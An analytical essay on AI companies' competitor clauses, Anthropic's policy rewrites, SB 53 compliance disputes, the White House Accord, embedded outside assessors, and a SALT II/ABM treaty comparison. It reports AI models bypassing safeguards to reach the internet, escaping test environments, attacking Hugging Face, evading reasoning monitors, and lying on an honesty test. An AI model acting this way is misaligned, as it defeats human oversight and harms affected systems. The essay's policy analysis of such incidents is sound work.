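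The law may discourage a company from using its clause. Once it has recognised a danger and installed a safeguard, it can hardly argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. The defence that a rival's model would have caused the harm anyway may also fail. Williams and colleagues compare this defence to one that might be raised over a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his disease. Each mine's operator could say that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let a company compare its security with that of openly available models, but it is unclear whether the same goes for other safeguards.

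These are arguments about what could happen. Williams and colleagues give no example of a company lowering a safeguard under one of these clauses, and their case would be stronger with one.

### Anthropic's third policy

In February 2026, Anthropic removed both the clause on lowering safeguards and the promise to pause from its policy. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations on its own.

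For some dangers, Anthropic's own commitments differ little from its recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other developers do, and expects to meet its own recommendation for the less advanced of these weapons. The gap is widest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such AI make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that not even the developer's own chief executive could get round the internal controls. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish reports on the risks. It says it cannot guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

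Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix that sets out what the company will do in response to its competitors. The terms below are from version 3.4, in force since 8 July.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay development and deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
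| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, as needed, until it does so |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which it could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

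Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to double, plausibly because of automated research. In July Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace would not count as a doubling, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

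The table has no row for a rival with an equally capable model and poor safeguards. Anthropic promises no delay in that situation, although the pressure to release would be greatest then. One careless competitor can cancel the promise in the middle row. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of providing the necessary evidence, the chance that all four would do so would be 66 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be 41 percent.

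The burden of proof has also moved. Under the 2024 clause, safeguards stayed in place unless Anthropic concluded that a rival's were weaker. Now the promise to delay takes effect only if Anthropic has good evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals are safe. Anthropic admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" and will have to use its judgment. Not knowing what rivals are doing can therefore now release Anthropic from a delay, even without a false alarm.

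In other respects the new policy is less vulnerable to accusations than the old one. It contains no clause allowing Anthropic to weaken existing protections because a rival has, and its last promise about competitors can only raise standards. If Anthropic judges that AI is creating high risk across the industry and goes ahead partly because others are creating that risk anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how it used the comparison. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the risk report. Since April the policy has also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause in situations the appendix does not cover.

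Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator harms only itself, whereas Anthropic argues that its restraint could leave everyone less safe. This argument depends on how much its research and example help, and a company has an obvious interest in rating its own contribution highly. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

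Anthropic's promise to pause already had conditions before the company rewrote its policy. It had an exception for emergencies from the beginning, and from October 2024 Anthropic could lower its required safeguards because of a competitor. The rewrite completed that change sixteen months later. The main objection to the rewrite is that it made an unconditional promise conditional. A promise to pause is most useful when competitors do not pause, and a company that will hold back only if its competitors are safe or far behind has given up the part that was hard to keep. Anthropic describes the old policy as applying regardless of what other developers did, which supports this objection but overstates how firm the old promise was.

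GovAI preferred honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company would not follow in practice, but worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A rival can justify this by pointing out that the company with the best-known promise to pause has withdrawn it.

### OpenAI's pause in 2026

If no company can slow down alone without falling behind, rivals should have taken advantage when OpenAI slowed down. In August 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, dates the delay to September and reports that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards to gain unauthorised access to the internet. In September OpenAI also withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

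At first, other companies also seemed to be slowing down. On 19 August, Siegler (2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, although the companies had no formal agreement (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had built a tool to block models' attempts to escape their test environments, similar to new monitoring at OpenAI. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September.

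Endorsing a pause demands much less of a company than pausing does. The clearest equivalent to OpenAI's pause came about three months later, on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in general releases of new advanced models. Lotz names no company besides OpenAI and Anthropic that had delayed training. The other rivals' support is better documented than any halt of their own.

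Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) notes that Amodei wants regulators to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to have the power to extend it. The trial is a unilateral commitment, though Anthropic had said in February that such commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. It is also modest, since 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei thinks the law should impose. Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

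These events count against the strongest form of the dilemma, because two leading companies slowed some of their work without a law or a binding agreement. They are a poor test of the erosion argument, because Williams and colleagues predicted what would happen after a company weakened its safeguards, and here the first mover strengthened them. OpenAI also had a pressing reason to stop regardless of what its rivals did, since it had just lost control of a model's internet access. Amodei called Anthropic's delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it, but he did not present it as reciprocating OpenAI's restraint. Both companies may also have expected regulation, since by August the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before release.

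The companies at least made it easier to see what each was doing. Anthropic invited in outside assessors, and a footnote to Amodei's November essay acknowledged that OpenAI had begun assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment that summer. Such public credit gives a rival some evidence that others are keeping up their safeguards. Anthropic's appendix requires evidence of this before its promise to match those safeguards applies.

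### Changing the policy instead of using the clause

No company is known to have invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI would have had to announce doing so. Anthropic's 2024 clause lapsed with the February rewrite, and the company repeats in its July policy that the situation it had feared, in which one developer pauses while others press on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have not invoked theirs, because a comparison made while classifying a model might never become public.

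In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that part was the threshold for automated research, the two promises about highly capable models could now bind Anthropic, but each would do so only if Anthropic also had the required evidence about its competitors. Either promise could oblige Anthropic to delay, but it would not lower a safeguard.

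The most important change that a company has made because of its competitors was Anthropic's decision to give up its promise to pause. Anthropic did this by rewriting its policy instead of using its 2024 competitor clause, so it never had to meet the clause's conditions. Such conditions restrain a company only while it keeps the clause. Under Anthropic's current rules, the board can approve a new version of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as long as the company publishes it by the day it takes effect.

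OpenAI also published a new framework on 18 November 2026, which covers safety over a frontier model's whole life cycle. InfoQ mentions it only briefly and does not say whether the April 2025 clause survived. The clause's conditions matter more than its permission to lower safeguards, because a company that can revise its framework at will can always lower them. Without the duty to acknowledge an adjustment and stay more protective than the rival, OpenAI could lower a safeguard without naming the competitor it was responding to, and that competitor would have no chance to show that OpenAI had misjudged it.

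## Who decides whether an AI company has broken its promise

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. When someone accuses a company of failing to do so, the public may wait a long time to learn whether the accusation is true, as a complaint against OpenAI shows. The complaint came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that has also criticised Google, xAI and Anthropic.

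### The missing risk assessments

The promise at issue is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, meaning humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For every danger except manipulation, OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing capability. A model in the second tier for loss of control, for example, does long and complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning.

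OpenAI wrote that it uses these tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". It also wrote that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches, in a system card (a company's report on a model's tests and safeguards) or elsewhere.

On 14 September, Forlini reported Midas's claim that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times: with a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards gave a tier or had a section matching any of the four dangers. Midas could find this out without inside information because the cards are public.

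OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had published tests of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks under the older policy. But Midas pointed out that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, the danger OpenAI had been warning about since its own models escaped a test environment in July.

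Midas's case is weakest on the tiers themselves. The words "where appropriate and practicable" allow OpenAI to say that a tier was neither. OpenAI had also described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory and admitted that its methods for manipulation were at an early stage. For cyberattacks, a reader can guess the tier from the "critical" rating, since both describe a model that can carry out advanced attacks on its own.

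OpenAI's reporting on loss of control is harder for the company to explain, because it had written that it currently estimates how severe and how likely this risk is and publishes the details. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. It also reported that Astra was less likely than an earlier model to violate safety restrictions. Evading such monitors is one mark of the second tier, but OpenAI did not state whether Astra had reached that tier.

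### What SB 53 requires

The law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they made under the framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can publish these summaries in a system card.

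The law counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a possible catastrophic risk, so a developer can hardly treat it as optional. But the law lets the developer choose how to assess that risk, and tiers are only one of the methods it allows. A court would therefore have to decide whether OpenAI's tests under the older policy also counted as assessments under the newer one, and whether scattered findings about evading monitors amounted to a summary of the risk.

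OpenAI's sincere belief that it complied might not protect it. The law forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This exception may cover OpenAI's statement that it is confident it complied, but it does not cover the duty to follow the framework, which a company can breach by honestly misreading the framework.

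Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (reproduced by Public.Law), only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so neither Midas nor a rival company can. The penalty depends on severity, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. Legislators had cut this maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. If each of the three releases counts as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. In September the company was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, roughly 470,000 times as much.

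A finding against OpenAI could still hurt its reputation far more than the fine. But the public may never learn what the Attorney General concluded. When Midas made an earlier complaint in February, his office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. An investigator who finds nothing wrong may not sue, and outsiders cannot tell that from an investigation that never began. A falsely accused company would then get no public finding in its favour.

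### The February complaint

Midas's earlier complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having high cybersecurity capability (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). Midas argued that under the Preparedness Framework this rating required extra safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Midas saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

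*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by calling the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Midas replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release.

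Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, saw no ambiguity in the documents. Encode had sponsored SB 53, so it had a stake in showing that the law had force. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out Midas's findings, reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with Calvin. They may well be right about the text, but none of them had authority to interpret it.

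The February complaint was more serious, because it alleged a missing safeguard and not just a missing publication. It was also harder to judge, because even if everyone had accepted OpenAI's reading, they would still have needed to know how autonomous the model was. In September, the main facts were public, and the argument was about what OpenAI was obliged to do.

The February dispute was still unresolved when OpenAI's models escaped in July. Fortune (2026) then reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for models in large-scale internal use. The article also mentioned the earlier complaint. An early ruling might have clarified what the safeguards had to include before OpenAI relied on them again.

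### The other companies

Midas has found similar problems elsewhere. Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update brought meaningful new capabilities. In February 2026 it released an updated version of its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google told Midas that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Midas to suspect that Deep Think had already been using the new model.

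In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher writes that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. The company argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks loss of control may be a greater danger in such a model, because people use it to act on computer systems. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI faced no penalty under it.

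Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework. Anthropic could also drop its promise to pause without breaching the framework, because that promise was in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

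A law that makes companies keep their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. If OpenAI had never published its tiers, Midas would have had a weaker case against it. SB 53 also lets a large developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company that dislikes a promise can replace it before the next release.

*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), an NPR story published by Iowa Public Radio, reported in July that a third-party review had found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. The promises were modest to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent,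 Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. These scores measure what companies promised, so even a company with a low score could be keeping all of its promises.

Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball defends this flexible approach, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should lead. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write technical standards, but she does not want the companies to write them either. She would prefer something like financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit sets the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Ball's argument is a good reason to leave the content of a framework open, but a weaker reason to let the company alone judge whether it followed the framework, because people rarely need inside knowledge to understand a published promise.

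Letting a company judge its own compliance causes problems even when everyone involved is honest. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that a model lacked the relevant capabilities, since admitting them could have meant a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but a rival would have found that hard to confirm from outside.

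### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI two months after Midas's September complaint, but mainly over a different matter. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, an order to hand over information, while continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

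He filed the suit on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, in its heading. It alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That resembles Midas's argument, but the court could rule on the attack without deciding whether OpenAI should have published a risk tier for Astra. No ruling on Midas's complaint is known.

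The investigation does show what a public authority can add. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number that no watchdog could have found by reading system cards. But Bonta also alleges obstruction. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if they are accurate, even the official with the power to demand evidence had to sue without most of it.

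OpenAI has supported some regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the company asked California to add rules to SB 53, saying it wanted to raise standards across the industry. A company that wanted a pretext to abandon its commitments would have had little reason to ask for stricter rules, although those rules would also bind its competitors.

### The White House Accord

President Trump preferred to let companies police themselves. On 29 September 2026 he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new term for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that companies "should" establish:

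1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

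The accord sets no penalty, names no government enforcer and does not require companies to publish the audits. Trump called it morally binding. The word "should" also makes a violation hard to prove, since a company without an outside auditor a year later can say it agreed only that it should have one.

The agreement's supporters see it as evidence that a divided industry can still agree on something. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "self-policing", and that his adviser David Sacks said they were accepting responsibility for safety. Huang argued that safety is how a company earns trust, which would give it a commercial reason to keep its word. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and left open the possibility of making the measures law.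 Companies can adopt such a text in a day and revise it as they learn what works, whereas legislation might take years.

The accord goes further than SB 53 by calling for an outsider to test whether a company's controls work. The California law requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors and to disclose how far they took part, but OpenAI can satisfy its own framework without using any, because it wrote only that it "may" seek outside advice.

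Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that such guardrails do not always work. Downs and colleagues judge an agreement by how much it changes what its parties would have done anyway. By that measure, the parts of the accord that the companies had already adopted are shallow.

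On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The fourth layer might have helped, because the warnings could have reached directors who did not run the company. But an audit that only the board sees cannot reassure a competitor. If Google suspected that Meta had weakened its controls, Google would have no right to see the report to Meta's directors, even if that report proved the suspicion wrong.

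### Assessors inside the companies

In the weeks after the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside organizations much deeper access. Anthropic announced its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Both companies work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI also gave access to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and to Transluce and Goodfire, which develop methods for understanding how models work.

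| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
| Assessors | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Like an employee's, for six METR staff | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

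Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. The company compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. A bank cannot send its examiners away, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. But METR can publish its findings, which bank examiners generally keep confidential.

METR has shown that it will criticise companies that cooperate with it. On 20 October it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, but it called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Two days later it reported on a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. A METR researcher and one from Redwood Research, another safety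 organisation, had found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors. They had also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

That is a better outcome than any Midas complaint has produced. The investigators had access, the company did not dispute what its promise meant, and it could fix the problem without admitting a violation.

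### Whether an assessor could settle a charge by a rival

Suppose OpenAI accuses Anthropic of quietly removing a safeguard. The METR staff at Anthropic may be able to find out within days whether it did, and Anthropic could not stop them from publishing the answer. METR also works inside OpenAI, so both companies have some reason to trust its competence. No earlier arrangement between AI companies came this close to producing a finding that both sides would accept.

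At OpenAI, the question might still fall outside the agreed scope, or the company might ask for a delay while its rival was deciding how to respond. Redaction is a problem at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In its October review, METR wrote that examples missing from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers had to take that judgment on trust. A competitor would also have to take a favourable judgment on trust, and would have more reason to doubt it.

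The same arithmetic applies when an assessor clears the accused company. In the earlier example, an accusation had a 64 percent chance of being true. Suppose such assessors expose 80 percent of real violations and wrongly report a violation in 5 percent of innocent cases. A clean report then lowers the chance that the company is guilty to about 27 percent. If scope limits and redactions mean that only half of real violations become public, the accuser would still put the chance at about 48 percent after a clean report.

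When an assessor works on terms agreed with the company, a critical report is more persuasive than a favorable one, because the company has no obvious motive to let the assessor invent faults. Such assessors are therefore better at confirming a true accusation than at dispelling a false one. But companies most need help dispelling false accusations when they are trying to stop a spiral of retaliation that began with a false alarm.

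The assessors may also have the wrong expertise for the dispute. METR's review assessed how dangerous Anthropic's models were, which is a different question from whether Anthropic kept a promise. A company can break a promise without raising the risk much, and it can still be dangerous if it keeps them all. In the Astra case, an assessor could establish whether OpenAI had privately estimated the risk of losing control, but would have no special authority to decide whether the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" excused the company from publishing a tier.

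Companies could fix some of this by contract. Two rivals could name the same assessor in advance, give it equal access to both companies, and let it answer a specific question from either one by a fixed date. They could let it publish a yes or no even when the reasons must stay secret. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced such terms. They would also need a forum for disputes about what a promise means, which arms control treaties provide through consultative commissions. The regular meetings under the White House Accord might become that forum, but so far the companies have agreed only to discuss standards there.

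## SALT II and the ABM Treaty: one agreement fell and one survived

In the mid-1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating both SALT II and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The United States stopped observing SALT II in 1986 but stayed in the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted a violation of that treaty and began to dismantle the radar involved. Because the same two governments argued over both agreements in the same years, comparing the agreements helps separate the effect of an accusation from other things that can end a commitment.

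### What each agreement limited

The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. Each country could protect two sites with interceptors, which a 1974 protocol cut to one, and neither could build a defence of its whole territory or lay the groundwork for one. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) points out that both governments had already concluded that such defences cost a lot and achieved little.

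SALT II, signed in 1979, limited the missiles and bombers themselves. Each side could have up to 1,200 launchers for missiles with several warheads, of which at most 820 could be for land-based intercontinental missiles. A ceiling of 1,320 covered these launchers plus bombers carrying cruise missiles. Each side could also introduce only one new type of intercontinental missile. Both sides were below the 1,200 limit when they signed. The United States had about 1,050 multiple-warhead launchers and the Soviet Union about 750, according to Reagan's (1986) *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*.

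Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each government watched the other through "national technical means", the treaties' term for satellites and other remote sensors. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide weapons from them.

The US Senate never approved SALT II, so the treaty never entered into force. In 1982 President Reagan pledged that the United States would not undercut it, or the expired 1972 Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The pledge was political and had no legal force. According to *Memorandum From Robert Linhard and Sven Kraemer*, when the Interim Agreement expired in 1977, the two governments worded their promises to keep observing it differently so that nobody could treat them as a binding agreement. Reagan's pledge worked much like an AI company's competitor clause,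 since it lasted only while he judged that the other side was matching it.

### Complaints in private

The ABM Treaty also provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise questions about compliance. They established it in December 1972, and it met in Geneva at least twice a year from 1973. Each country sent a commissioner and advisers. The Commission had no neutral member and could not issue rulings, and it could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed.

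Sidney Graybeal, the first US commissioner, defended this privacy in testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He argued that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders concluded that someone had cheated and that the agreements were failing.

One of the disputes began in 1973, when the United States noticed new silos at Soviet missile sites. If the silos were for missiles, they broke the Interim Agreement's ban on new launchers. The Soviet side replied that the silos were hardened launch-control posts. As more intelligence came in, American analysts reached the same conclusion, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977. The Commission kept the false alarm from escalating, but resolving it took about four years.

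The Commission also allowed an accused government to change its conduct without admitting a violation. From 1973 American crews put large prefabricated shelters over missile silos during construction work, and the Soviet side complained that these hid the silos from its satellites. The United States insisted that the shelters only kept out the weather, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. When the United States asked whether the Soviet Union was testing an air defence radar against ballistic missiles, the Soviet side also denied any violation, and the activity stopped a short time later.

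### How SALT II ended

By the 1980s American officials were making their charges in public. One charge was that a missile they called the SS-25 was a second new type, when SALT II permitted only one. The Soviet Union had declared the SS-24 as its new type. It described the SS-25 as a modernised version of the SS-13, a 1960s design, according to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*. SALT II allowed modernisation but limited changes to a missile's dimensions and throw-weight, the load it can carry. The US arms control agency estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile's throw-weight and overestimated the new one's, according to *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, a press article in the CIA Reading Room.

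The Soviet Union did not disclose its missiles' specifications, so the Americans had to calculate them, partly from telemetry, the data a missile radios to the ground during a test. The other main charge was that Soviet engineers encrypted too much of this data. SALT II allowed encryption unless it impeded verification, but did not list the data that had to stay readable. Another article in the CIA Reading Room, *SALT Shakers*, explains that both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and that a more specific rule would have forced the United States to disclose what its intelligence services could do. Graybeal had told the senators in 1979 that the vague wording would make Soviet conduct easier to challenge, but it also helped the Soviets defend that conduct. The encryption made the dispute over the SS-25 harder to settle.

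In June 1985 Reagan decided to keep observing the limits and had a missile submarine dismantled to stay within them. Moscow responded by accusing him of "crawling" out of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. On 27 May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. It exceeded the ceiling of 1,320 later that year, when it equipped its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles.

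In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, Poindexter told the president that at a special session of the Commission in July, the Soviet side said it was in full compliance and rejected Reagan's proposal for mutual restraint outside the treaty. The bomber entered service on 28 November.

In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan called Soviet noncompliance the "primary reason" for his decision. The internal memos suggest that it was not the only reason. In the April 1986 *Memorandum From the Vice President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Gregg)*, Gregg and Watson, two aides to Vice President Bush, explained the decision's timing. They wrote that the United States had two old submarines it could scrap that summer to stay under the ceiling. By November it would have none left, and the armed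 forces would have to cut up "perfectly good systems" to make room for the 131st bomber, the first time the limit would force them to give up something they wanted to keep.

Gregg and Watson also thought it would be very difficult, if not impossible, for the Soviet Union to return to compliance, because it was already deploying the SS-25. Exceeding the limit was therefore inevitable, although Reagan's statement invited Moscow to use the remaining months to return to compliance. Better compliance might not have been enough anyway, because Reagan had also demanded that the Soviet Union reverse its military build-up and negotiate seriously about reductions.

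In his statement, he spent several paragraphs criticizing the treaty's terms as unequal and too permissive. By his own figures, Soviet forces had grown to within a few launchers of the 820 and 1,200 ceilings, which suggests Moscow was still respecting them. The White House dropped the 1972 Interim Agreement at the same time. Linhard and Kraemer acknowledged only one unambiguous Soviet violation of that agreement and objected mainly that it let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States.

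This fits the description of a pretext fairly well, but not completely. For four years Reagan had observed a treaty he disliked, and he promised not to deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union. The American complaints about the SS-25 and encryption were probably sincere, but Reagan acted on them when keeping the limits was about to become burdensome.

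### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory and facing outward. Nitze and Timbie explain this rule in *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President*. Large radars were the part of a missile defence that took longest to build. A radar on the border facing outward can warn of an attack, but one in the interior might also track warheads over the country and guide interceptors towards them. If neither side built radars in the interior, each would have years of notice before the other could defend its whole territory.

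The Krasnoyarsk radar was deep inland, and its antenna faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. But Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who worked on defence, wrote in a reference note that the radar contradicted the treaty because of the direction it faced (Katayev, 1986).

The radar did violate the treaty, as the Americans said, but they were probably wrong about its purpose. Washington suggested in public that Moscow might be preparing a nationwide missile defence. According to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), the CIA had concluded in June 1986 that the radar was meant to close a gap in the Soviet early-warning network, and that its builders had chosen an inland site to save money and be near transport. The CIA report stayed secret until 2000.

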